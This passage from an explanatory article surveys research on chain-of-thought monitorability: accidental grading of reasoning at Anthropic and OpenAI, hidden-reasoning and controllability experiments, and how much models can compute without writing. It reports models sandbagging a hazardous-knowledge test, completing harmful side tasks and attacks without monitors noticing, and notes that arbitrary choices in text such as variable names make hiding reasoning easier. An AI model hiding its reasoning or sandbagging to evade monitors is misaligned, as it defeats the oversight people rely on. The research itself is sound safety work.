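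In the same work, OpenAI found that two of its largest reinforcement learning runs had not materially reduced monitorability. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published a year later, is more pessimistic. It reports that models with better pretraining or certain architectural changes can solve more without a chain of thought, and that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. OpenAI calls measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies but expects monitoring to get harder as models improve. The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar view from testing models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

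## Chains of thought graded by accident in released models

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that they had unintentionally trained released models with rewards that could depend on the chain of thought. These models were among the most capable in the world, and the pressure was weak and spread over enormous training runs, whereas the experiments with penalised words applied strong pressure to small models. OpenAI looked for damage and found none that it could measure. How reassuring this is depends on how small or rare an effect its measurements could have detected.

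### What the companies disclosed

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that a technical error gave the code that computes rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a task). The affected episodes all involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, or a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Redwood Research gives the 8% figure for all three models.

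A grader that can see the reasoning won't necessarily penalize it. A program that checks a spreadsheet's total, for example, might ignore the extra text. But in some cases the reward came from a preference model, a network that scores responses by how good they seem. Such a model could give a good answer a lower score because the reasoning before it looked careless or alarming. Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

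In one of its tests, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model solved them just as well. This is mildly reassuring, because it means the model probably doesn't store information in its exact choice of words on these problems. But the test can't detect reasoning that the model left out. In SHADE-Arena, where a model has to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of attempts with long chains of thought, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. The error could have caused this difference, or Mythos Preview could simply be more capable.

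In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed a similar mistake in several models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. Its graders were language models that scored transcripts, and some of them had received the chain of thought as well as the answer. OpenAI discovered this when it ran a new system for automatically detecting such grading on past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes, according to Redwood Research.

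The timing was awkward because Korbak, Carroll and Baker had earlier described OpenAI's "ongoing commitment" not to apply optimisation pressure directly to its leading models' reasoning. They had also announced that OpenAI would start reporting how well its models can control their reasoning, beginning with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

### How the monitorability score works

Much of OpenAI's evidence relies on a score from the research behind its comparison of large and small models. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), had a second model, the monitor, read the first model's output and predict whether it had done some particular thing, such as cheat on a test. The score multiplies two rates:

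monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor's true positive rate is the share of cases having the behaviour that it flags, and its true negative rate is the share of cases lacking the behaviour that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags cases by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags every case scores 1 × 0 = 0.

Guan and colleagues chose this product because the rate of misbehavior varies between models and during a single model's training. The F1 score, which Utz and colleagues used for cell nuclei, depends on that rate. Suppose a monitor correctly classifies 99% of cheating answers and 99% of honest ones. If half the answers are cheating, F1 is 0.99. If only one in a hundred is, the monitor rightly flags 99 out of 10,000 answers and wrongly flags another 99. F1 then falls to 0.66, while the product is 0.98 in both cases.

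To calculate the two rates, researchers have to know what the model did. In some evaluations, they can infer this from the outcome. For example, if a coding task is impossible and the program still passes its tests, the model must have subverted the tests. In other evaluations, experts list the theorems that could lead to the right answer, and the monitor checks whether the reasoning behind a correct answer uses one of them. A model that gives a wrong answer may also have used a listed theorem and then made an arithmetic error, so there are no clear negatives, and the score is just the true positive rate.

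The remaining tests add something to the prompt, such as a hint, and the monitor judges whether the addition influenced the answer. These tests use the optimistic count that Fu and colleagues warned about, so the monitor has to flag only the minimum share of hinted answers that the hint must have caused. If a model picks the hinted answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it, that minimum is 60/85, or about 71%. A monitor that flags at least 71% of the hinted answers gets a true positive rate of 1, and one that flags 50% gets 0.50/0.71, or about 0.7.

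For these tests, the second factor is the square root of the product of two true negative rates, one for prompts without the hint and one for prompts where the model saw the hint but chose another answer. A monitor therefore can't get a high score by doing well only on prompts without the hint.

The full suite has 24 test environments. OpenAI acknowledges that each evaluation covers a single aspect of the reasoning, that many properties remain untested, and that the tests may not be realistic enough to predict how well monitors detect misbehaviour in ordinary use. But the tests did detect the damage when Guan and colleagues deliberately trained models with a reward that acted on the chain of thought.

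### OpenAI's evidence

OpenAI first checked whether seeing the reasoning had changed the graders' scores. Graders that saw the reasoning agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two graders that didn't see it agreed with each other when given slightly different prompts. Any effect of seeing the reasoning was therefore no larger than that of a small change in the prompt.

OpenAI then looked at the models' monitorability scores, which stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. It also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the score was unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

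Finally, OpenAI ran experiments to find out how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one put more samples under grading pressure than the accident had in any released model, and the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, changed little. These experiments are probably the most useful part of the evidence, because a steady score in a released model could mean either that the pressure was harmless or that there was too little of it to matter. They suggest that these properties change little even under more pressure than the released models received.

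### An effect too rare to measure

OpenAI showed an early draft of its findings to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and later added answers to the most important questions from Redwood's reviewer. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI. Learning about the grading had made the reviewer more concerned about deploying these models, and the reviewer's personal judgement was that the evidence removed about 80% of that added concern.

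All of OpenAI's comparisons could still miss a small effect. Two graders without access to the reasoning might disagree on 3% of transcripts just because their prompts differ. If access to the reasoning changed the score in a further 1%, nobody could tell from these comparisons.

The reviewer also describes a much rarer effect. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, the model mentions in its reasoning that it has its own goals and wants power to pursue them. The grader marks down those trajectories and otherwise ignores the reasoning. During training, the model learns to stop mentioning such goals. Its other reasoning doesn't change, so a monitor can still tell which theorem it used or whether it subverted a test, and the monitorability score stays the same.

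For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the share of all trajectories in which the model would have lost reward is

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

or 1.5 in 100,000. (The review prints 1.5 in 10,000, which would be correct for an effect in 1% of the affected trajectories.) OpenAI keeps the size of its training runs secret, but the reviewer guesses that this one might have involved ten trillion tokens. If the 1.5% applies to the whole run, the penalised trajectories would contain 150 million tokens. At an average of 10,000 tokens each, that is 15,000 trajectories in which the model lost reward for the same kind of remark.

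It is hard to say whether that would be enough. The reviewer assumes weak pressure adds up in proportion to its strength. On that assumption, if the reasoning's effect on the reward is one ten-thousandth as large as the reward's usual variation, training on a billion trajectories should change the reasoning about as much as training on 100,000 in which the reasoning alone determined the reward. Simple forms of reinforcement learning behave this way when each update is small, and the reviewer knows of no strong evidence that larger systems behave differently.

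On this basis, an effect in 1% of the affected trajectories could amount to more reinforcement learning than almost any published study of declining monitorability has used. The 0.1% example involves a tenth as much, so the comparison is less certain.

Grading the chain of thought might also easily train a model to stop mentioning its goals if it can solve its task without doing so. The model would then be leaving out a remark rather than moving computation elsewhere.

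The reviewer puts the chance that the grading suppressed this or other concerning content at perhaps 3%. If a model had mentioned such goals in one affected trajectory in a thousand, OpenAI's staff, or the models that scan its transcripts for anomalies, might well have detected this. The staff also told the reviewer that they considered the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons.

Even if it did, the chain of thought would probably still reveal an attempt to do something harmful. Developers would mainly lose evidence that the model had harmful goals. Later models trained on the model's output could also pick up the misalignment without anyone having seen a sign of it.

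OpenAI's null result is therefore good evidence against a broad effect. If the grading had made the models' reasoning generally vaguer, the score would probably have fallen, as it did when Guan and colleagues applied pressure on purpose. But the result is weak evidence about any particular rare remark, because an average over 24 environments hardly depends on what happens in a few trajectories per 100,000. The experiments with larger doses don't settle the question, since training may change some properties of reasoning much faster than others. The reviewer would like OpenAI to repeat them with properties closer to the actual concern, such as how often a model mentions misaligned tendencies.

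The reviewer also suggests a better way to measure the pressure. OpenAI could average the difference in reward between graders that see the chain of thought and graders that don't, using several prompts for each, and divide it by the usual variation in reward. This would show how much of the reward depended on the reasoning, whereas rates of agreement give only a loose upper limit.

The case is also more convincing to readers who trust OpenAI more. It looks very reasonable to those who assume the missing details are favourable, and somewhat weaker to those who rely only on the published evidence. The reviewer says it is "absolutely not convincing" to readers who suspect OpenAI of reporting selectively.

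### Criticism of the companies' processes

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* is harsher about how the mistakes happened. It describes three incidents. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic seems to have been unclear about whether it wanted to keep the reasoning away from the reward at all. With Opus 4.6, a technical error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. A separate error, the one behind the 8% figure, went unnoticed while Anthropic trained several models.

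Redwood Research argues that simply looking at what the reward code received in 100 random episodes would probably have caught the largest error. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that a sample of 100 includes none of them is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would catch an error affecting 0.01% of episodes only about 1% of the time. For large-scale checks, Redwood suggests changing only the reasoning in random transcripts and testing whether the reward changes.

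Redwood estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours of work, and setting up a fairly reliable check a couple of person-weeks. These estimates are rough, since Redwood describes its account of what went wrong inside Anthropic as wild speculation, but they suggest that the error would have been easy to prevent. Redwood is more worried that companies will make similar mistakes with more dangerous models, while AI systems do more of the development and people check less of it.

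Anthropic had already conceded part of this in its risk update. It wrote that errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes pose no significant safety risk at Mythos Preview's level of capability, but reflect "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". Redwood acknowledges that Anthropic's safety case relied little on readable reasoning, so protecting that reasoning had not been a top priority. In the same post, which came before OpenAI's disclosure, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward.

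OpenAI's main remedy is the automatic detection system. The reviewer thinks it may well solve this problem, but doubts that avoiding accidental grading is enough to keep reasoning monitorable. Both companies train new models on the output of older ones, which can pass on habits of reasoning. Anthropic traces one such lineage back to early models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Mythos Preview also sometimes writes reasoning-like text in its answers, where ordinary training grades it.

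Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that indirect pressure of this kind explains more of what Claude models leave out of their reasoning than the accidents do. He also expects that training against the chain of thought mostly changes whether a model writes down thoughts it doesn't need to write, and doesn't make it much better at working without text. If he is right, accidents like these are much more likely to make a model leave thoughts out of its text than to move its reasoning into hidden computation.

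### What later system cards report

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for them reports that technical errors exposed the chain of thought to supervision again after doing so with Mythos Preview, this time in a small fraction of episodes. Anthropic therefore tested whether the model had become harder to monitor.

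On the tests that look for known solution paths, Mythos 5 was about as monitorable as earlier Claude models. Anthropic didn't run the tests that add hints or other influences to the prompt, because such additions had changed recent Claude models' behaviour too little for the score to be informative. This is a general weakness of the score, since researchers can measure how well a monitor detects a behaviour only if the model shows enough of it.

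Another test measures *controllability*, how often a model follows an instruction about its own reasoning, such as not to use a certain word. Korbak and colleagues treat it as an early warning, because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to hide things in it. The UK's AI Security Institute found that an early version of Mythos 5 followed such instructions 64% of the time, compared with 78% for Mythos Preview and 30% for Claude Opus 4.8. The results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, so a low figure may mean only that nobody had found the right wording.

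The institute also found Mythos 5 better than either of the other models at completing harmful side tasks undetected. In Anthropic's tests, it did worse at this than Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to the choice of tasks and monitors, and concludes that Mythos 5 is probably harder to monitor than recent Opus models and about as easy to monitor as Mythos Preview, or slightly easier.

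Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports higher controllability than in any earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview. Anthropic calls this weak evidence that monitoring has become harder. On SHADE-Arena, with its most effective prompt, Mythos 5.1 completed side tasks and escaped detection about as often with extended reasoning off as with it at the maximum setting, and it wrote very little even at the maximum. This result may matter more than the controllability finding, because it suggests that a monitor could have little to read.

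None of these figures isolates the effect of accidental grading, because the models differ in many other ways. Retraining the same model without the error would isolate it, but that is expensive for the largest models. A reader of Redwood's post on Anthropic suggested a cheaper test. The error in Mythos Preview affected only computer use, office work and some science and mathematics, so researchers could check whether the model controls its reasoning differently on those tasks than on software engineering. A clear difference would suggest that the grading had an effect, but finding none would not rule one out, because the effect could have spread to other tasks, as it did when Skaf and colleagues' model began to avoid names that nobody had penalised.

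## How hard it is to reason inside innocent-looking text

A reasoning model can move computation out of the readable part of its chain of thought only if it can do that computation elsewhere. It might do it in text that seems to be about another subject, or in its activations without writing anything. Experiments from 2026 suggest that models are still poor at reasoning in disguised text but are quickly getting better at working without text.

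### Messages, codes and hidden reasoning

Schulz and colleagues distinguish three abilities that people tend to lump together as steganography. In *steganographic messaging*, the model conceals information it already has in ordinary-looking text, as CycleGAN did with its faint code. In *encoded reasoning*, the model works through a problem step by step in text that may be hard to read but isn't disguised as anything else, as Skaf and colleagues' model did with its substitute letters. In *steganographic reasoning*, or hidden reasoning for short, the model works through one problem in text that appears to be about another.

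Developers would like to show that a model hasn't planned sabotage by having a monitor read everything it writes. If a certain kind of sabotage takes pages of reasoning to plan, the model can't do that reasoning without writing, and the monitor finds no such planning, then none took place. Encoded reasoning doesn't threaten this argument much, because a monitor can flag text it can't read. Nor does hiding a message in ordinary text, because that isn't planning. But the argument fails if the model can plan the sabotage in what looks like a discussion of a spreadsheet.

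Nobody has yet observed hidden reasoning in a production model. This could be because training puts little pressure on the chain of thought, because models can't control what they write there, or because the skill is hard to learn. Schulz and colleagues tested the last explanation by prompting and training models to hide their reasoning. They switched off the chain of thought and used the visible answer instead, so that poor control over the chain of thought couldn't explain a failure.

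### Why silent performance is the baseline

Each test of hidden reasoning combined a cover task, such as a mathematics question, with an unrelated side task. The model had to record the side task's intermediate results within its answer to the cover task. The messaging tests supplied those results in the prompt, and the encoded reasoning tests had no cover task. A second language model rated how suspicious each answer looked, and *encoding accuracy* measured the share of intermediate results that someone who knew the code could recover.

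High encoding accuracy doesn't prove that the model reasoned in the text. It might have worked out the results internally and then written them down, which is only messaging. Schulz and colleagues therefore also measured how often the same model got the side task right when it had to answer immediately. If a model is right 90% of the time with or without the hidden text, the text may have contributed nothing, but if its accuracy drops to 50% without the text, it probably relied on the text.

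The comparison is useful only if the side task is hard to do silently. One side task was a running sum, in which the model adds a series of numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 2 or 3. The other was a shell game, in which a ball starts under one of five cups, a series of moves rearranges the cups, and the model must say where the ball ends up.

A transformer can take a shortcut on the sums because the order of the numbers doesn't matter. It can collect them all at once, find the total and take the remainder. A longer list requires more parallel work but no more sequential steps.

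The order of moves matters in the shell game, so counting the moves of each kind is not enough to find where the ball ends up. Suppose the places are numbered 0 to 4 and the ball starts at 0. One move shifts every cup up one place, with the cup at 4 going to 0. The other swaps the cups at 0 and 1, and also those at 3 and 4. A shift followed by a swap takes the ball to 1 and back to 0, while a swap followed by a shift takes it to 1 and then to 2.

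The order of moves also matters with three or four cups, but mathematicians can break those rearrangements down into a few stages in which order doesn't matter, and a network can handle each stage by counting. The moves in the shell game generate a group of 60 rearrangements called A5, the smallest group that has no such breakdown. Computer scientists conjecture that no fixed number of parallel counting steps can track these rearrangements over arbitrarily long sequences. Formally, the task is complete for the complexity class NC¹, which they believe is larger than TC⁰, the class that limits an ordinary transformer answering at once. If they are right, a transformer with a fixed number of layers must write down intermediate positions once the sequence is long enough.

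Ten moves may be too few to force a model to write out its reasoning. A network could combine neighbouring moves in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. This would take four rounds for ten moves and ten rounds for a thousand, so a model with dozens of layers might in principle manage a short game silently. Schulz and colleagues prompted models with ten moves and acknowledge that the theory doesn't settle what a model can do at that length, so they also measured silent performance.

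### What models learned

Eight leading models first received a method of hiding results, along with worked examples. Several could hide a message accurately without looking suspicious. When they had to hide reasoning instead, almost every answer was either accurate or inconspicuous, but not both. The models recorded the first few intermediate results correctly and guessed the rest. They had apparently computed a few steps silently and written them down, without using what they had written to continue. On the shell game, no model did better with hidden reasoning than with no written reasoning.

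Reinforcement learning produced the same gap. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, was trained on a five-step running sum, with more reward for accurate and unsuspicious answers. It reached near-perfect accuracy on encoded reasoning almost immediately and on messaging within about 100 training steps. Its accuracy on hidden reasoning had reached only 69% at the last evaluation, at step 760.

Even 69% overstates what the model had learned, because guessing gives 50%. It always got the first of the five results right but was close to chance on the last three. If it got the second right 95% of the time, the average would be (100 + 95 + 3 × 50) / 5, or 69%. A model that could do two steps silently and then guessed would score about the same. Messaging carried the same penalty for suspicious text, so the need to look innocent doesn't explain the failure. Letting the model invent its own method didn't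 help.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model already produces now and then, so the model may have been capable of hidden reasoning but never found it. Schulz and colleagues therefore also trained six models on correct examples. The table gives the number of training steps each model needed to reach 95% encoding accuracy:

| Model | Sum: messaging | Sum: hidden reasoning | Shell game: messaging | Shell game: hidden reasoning |
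|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | not by 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | not by 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | not by 21,000 | 1,900 | not by 19,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | not by 2,000 | no test | no test |

Encoded reasoning never took more than 200 training steps to learn. When models learned hidden reasoning, they needed 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as for messaging. They failed to learn it in five of the eleven tests, but two of those failures are weak evidence, because the training of Inkling and of Qwen on the shell game stopped after only twice as many steps as messaging had needed. There is no obvious pattern in which models succeeded. For example, gpt-oss-120B learned to hide its work on the shell game fairly quickly but never learned to hide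 its work on the supposedly easier sum.

Schulz and colleagues changed one of the recorded results to check whether the successful models used their hidden text. A model that was computing silently would have ignored the error and continued with the correct values. None did this beyond the first three or four positions. Some carried the error forward, and others lost track altogether. Altered text is an unusual input, so the test shows only that the text overrides whatever the model has computed silently when the two conflict. Schulz and colleagues call the evidence good but not conclusive.

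The researchers suspect that hidden reasoning is hard because, while producing a single token, the model has to read its last hidden result, update it, record the new one and continue a sensible answer to another question. Messaging and encoded reasoning each require only some of these steps. The experiments weren't designed to test this idea, but it would explain why one cover task was much easier.

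### A cover task that made hiding easy

That cover task was a packing puzzle, whose answers contain many repetitive and arbitrary choices. A model doesn't need to work on the puzzle while making these choices, so it can work on the side task instead.

GPT-5.5 was the only one of nine models to learn hidden reasoning on this puzzle from the prompt alone. It kept a running sum correctly through 24 steps and gave the right final answer 92% of the time. Without written reasoning it was right 46% of the time, and guessing would give 50%, so it must have relied almost entirely on the hidden text. In theory, a transformer could use a shortcut for this sum at any length, but GPT-5.5 evidently couldn't do so over 24 steps.

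With reinforcement learning on the same puzzle, the small Qwen model went from chance to 100% encoding accuracy in about 20 steps. That training rewarded each correct intermediate result, which ordinary training wouldn't do. When Schulz and colleagues rewarded only the final answer, the small model stayed at chance. But a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, always answered correctly by step 30, and its hidden intermediate results became accurate even though the training didn't reward them. This is the most worrying result in the study, because the reward resembles those used in practice. However, the prompt still explained how to hide the results, so the model only had to discover that doing so was useful.

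Schulz and colleagues find their results reassuring overall. They explicitly asked models to hide their reasoning, and the side tasks were far simpler than planning an escape, so a model in ordinary training should find hidden reasoning harder. This could be too optimistic, because someone might find a method that is as easy as the packing puzzle and works in any text. The budget also limited reinforcement learning to small and medium-sized models, although the more capable model tended to be the one that succeeded. AI agents' transcripts are also full of arbitrary choices, such as variable names, and they recommend that monitors pay particular attention to these.

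### Control over the chain of thought

A model that hides reasoning in its chain of thought also has to control what it writes there. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that, in a test of this control, 13 models followed instructions about their own reasoning, such as to use only lower-case letters, in only 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. The models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it.

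Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning and further training reduced it. During reinforcement learning on mathematics, one small open model's score fell more than tenfold. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly. These results suggested that control might stay low as developers trained models to reason for longer.

Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported much more control in the company's new model. Long reasoning is harder to control, so the fairest comparison is between chains of thought of similar length. Among those with 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction in 1.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. The UK's AI Security Institute got higher figures in its own tests, 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol, and also found that longer reasoning was harder to control.

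Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, the opposite of the earlier trend. OpenAI was fairly confident that it hadn't put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, and quite confident that an architecture change wasn't responsible. It was still looking for the cause when it released the model.

A model with more control over what it writes can't necessarily hide reasoning there. In one example, a trivia question came with an instruction to think about anything else. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly, while GPT-5.5 and Sol both discussed the question. But remembering a fact takes no written reasoning, so Astra's description probably didn't contain any hidden reasoning.

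OpenAI's more demanding test used mathematics problems that take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra had to solve them secretly while working on software. It solved some, but a monitor that could read the whole transcript always detected this. Sol failed almost completely on some problems it could normally solve. OpenAI concludes that Astra can't hide reasoning it needs to write down.

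OpenAI's result agrees with Schulz and colleagues' results, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds because OpenAI only prompted the model. The small Qwen model failed at hidden reasoning when prompted and when trained by reinforcement learning with an ordinary cover task, but it learned to hide a running sum after 10,200 steps of supervised training. OpenAI also told its monitor to look for irrelevant mathematics. In practice, the people setting up a monitor may not know what kind of hidden task it should look for.

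### How much models can do without writing

The easier way for computation to leave the text is to move into the activations. Researchers measure how much a model can do there by its *time horizon* without written reasoning, which is the time a person would need for tasks that the model gets right half the time. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated that this horizon was 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on mathematics and found that it had been doubling every nine months. At that rate, the best models would have reached about seven minutes by September 2026.

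The AI Security Institute measured 30.9 minutes for Astra on competition mathematics and 3.6 minutes for Sol. At the earlier rate, getting from 3.5 to 30.9 minutes would have taken more than two years. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its score.

A broader estimate, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, used 37 sets of tasks, but Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, which left too few hard tasks to show where its performance falls to half. Fitting a curve to the sets that need only a short answer gave a horizon of 150 minutes. The experimenters then added ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assumed Astra would fail them all, which reduced the estimate to about 19 minutes, with a range from eight minutes to an hour. Their own guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

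The assumption of total failure is hard to justify. One commenter thought that Astra might well get around half of real two- to four-hour tasks right, and that the data support only a lower limit of about eight minutes. The comparison with GPT-5.5 on the same tasks doesn't depend on that assumption. Without written reasoning, Astra solved 77% of a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPT-5.5 solved 39%. On chains of up to ten lookups, where each result leads to the next, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.5 scored 63%. The gap was much smaller on sudoku puzzles, of which Astra solved 31% and GPT-5.5 solved 25%.

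Text unrelated to the problem can also help. When the experimenters added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt, Astra's score on the mathematics problems rose by about 12 percentage points. Extra tokens, whatever their content, give a transformer more places to compute in parallel. In an ordinary transformer they don't add any sequential steps, which would explain why such text can't replace written reasoning in general.

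*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that the better a model predicts text after pretraining, the more it can later do without written reasoning. OpenAI found the same relationship in its November study. Every developer tries to improve prediction, so models may become more capable without written reasoning even if nobody trains against the chain of thought.

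Architecture may matter too. draganover cites a news report that Astra is a *looped transformer*, which runs some of its layers several times for each token. This would let the model take more steps between one word and the next, and would weaken any argument that relies on a fixed number of layers. There would still be a limit. OpenAI's chief scientist has put the depth of its frontier models within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and if that covers Astra, its depth is at most about twice GPT-4's even with looping.

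### Long tasks and short tasks

For tasks that need long reasoning, the chain of thought still seems to be good evidence. OpenAI found that when Astra was not told to hide anything, its chains of thought revealed less than Sol's, mainly because they were shorter or empty. In three kinds of test, the difference largely disappeared when the two models wrote about the same amount. It remained in two others because Astra gave a plausible independent reason for an answer that something in the prompt had influenced.

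Long reasoning can also become hard to read without being disguised. The AI Security Institute found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than earlier models and more often uses phrases whose meaning is unclear. People can generally still follow its reasoning, but if the trend continued, it would lead towards encoded reasoning, which every model in Schulz and colleagues' supervised tests learned easily.

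On short tasks, an innocent-looking chain of thought is weak evidence that a model is behaving well. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor reading the chain of thought caught less than 11% of the resulting failures, compared with nearly all of Sol's. Choosing a wrong answer takes hardly any reasoning, so Astra had little to hide. Part of OpenAI's production monitoring system, which reads the whole transcript, caught almost none of either model's failures, because a deliberate mistake looks like an honest one.

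Monitors do better when the actions themselves are incriminating. In another test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted target. Astra wrote much less when the prompt merely mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, and some successful attacks involved no written reasoning. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack.

The boundary between short and long tasks is moving. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the AI Security Institute report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some properties that monitoring depends on are weakening faster than they expected.

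Commenters on the estimate of Astra's time horizon disagree about how serious this already is. One argues that a few minutes' worth of silent planning is enough to think of harmless-looking ways to explore an escape, and that a model can do this repeatedly during a long task. Another replies that even an hour's worth is too little for ambitious long-term plans or for evading good monitors, though they doubt that companies will be competent enough to have good monitors. Repetition probably helps less than the first commenter fears, because a model can only build one long plan from many short bursts of thought if it carries results from each burst to the next. If it does this in its text, it faces the problem that most models failed to solve in Schulz and colleagues' tests, although it might also be able to use files or other records of its actions.

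The time horizon also varies by task. In the sets where the experimenters could estimate a separate horizon, Astra's ranged from about 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle, to 2.6 hours for judging another agent's behaviour from its actions. A developer who wants to argue that a model would have to write down its plans for some harmful act needs to measure how well it can do that kind of planning silently, because its horizon on competition mathematics could greatly overstate or understate that ability.

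## How to test whether computation has moved

To test whether a legibility intervention has moved computation, researchers have to look outside the channel it targets and compare the model with a control that had the same training without the intervention. The control matters because ordinary differences in training can look like displacement, as in Zhang's retrained but unpruned vision models. A model's time horizon without written reasoning can't replace this comparison, because it shows how much hidden computation the model could do, not whether the intervention moved any computation out of the targeted channel.

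A sensible first step is to measure how much of the model's performance the legible part can account for, since a large shortfall is a reason to look for computation elsewhere.

### Keep only the legible part

Researchers remove everything they can't read and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Suppose its loss is 3.0 nats (the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms). The loss is 3.4 with only the legible part and 5.0 with everything *ablated*, or knocked out. The *loss recovered* is

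(5.0 − 3.4) / (5.0 − 3.0) = 80%

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* applies this formula at one place in a model, where the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activations. A score of 0% means the model performs as it does with those activations set to zero. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) scores circuits the same way, but its 0% is the model's performance on deliberately altered inputs.

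A low score shows that opaque computation remains, but a high score is harder to interpret because it depends on the ablated model's loss. If that loss were 11.0 nats, about what the model would get by guessing among 60,000 tokens, the same legible part would score (11.0 − 3.4) / (11.0 − 3.0), or 95%.

The missing 20% can also represent much of the model's capability, because loss falls slowly as training compute increases. If a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.4 nats, the legible part alone is only as good as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that GPT-4, with an autoencoder of 16 million features in place, kept 98.2% by the usual formula, but its loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

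The shortfall may also be concentrated in a few tokens. An average of 0.4 nats could mean that the legible part predicts every token slightly worse, or that it has no extra loss on 95% of tokens and 8 nats more on the other 5%, where it gives the right token about 3,000 times less probability. Measuring the loss token by token distinguishes these cases, which matters when the concern is a rare skill.

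Some researchers report the share of the variation in activations that an autoencoder reproduces, which can be even more misleading. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), this figure was 99.96% for Qwen-2.5-7B, even though the autoencoder missed 33% of the variation in all directions but one. That one direction accounted for about 99.9% of the total variation, and the autoencoder reproduced it almost exactly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that published figures for the variation left unexplained measure different things and aren't interchangeable.

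### Disturb the rest

The loss recovered doesn't show which of the discarded parts mattered. To find out, researchers can disturb one supposedly unimportant part at a time and leave the rest of the model intact. If removing a side channel raises the loss by 0.05 nats in the control and by 0.30 in the treated model, the treated model relies on that channel more, and computation has probably moved there.

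The result of ablating part of a model depends on what replaces the original activations, which can be zeros, an average, or the activations from another input (called *resampling*). *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-examined a well-known circuit in GPT-2 that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the right name. In the original study, the circuit preserved 87% of the model's preference for that name. With other reasonable ways of ablating the rest of the model, the same circuit could score above 100% or below zero.

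Often no way to replace activations is clearly correct, because each tests something slightly different. Replacing them with their average preserves whatever stays the same across the inputs, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. Setting them to zero removes that information too.

Ablating the rest of a model also changes the inputs to the parts researchers keep. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits that automatic methods had found in language models. In 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs, the circuit with the better score on the usual measure reproduced the model's behaviour less well on new prompts. Restoring selected signals from the intact model reversed 96 of 100 persistent errors. The final LayerNorm distorted Drori's small circuits in a similar way, so Drori froze its divisors.

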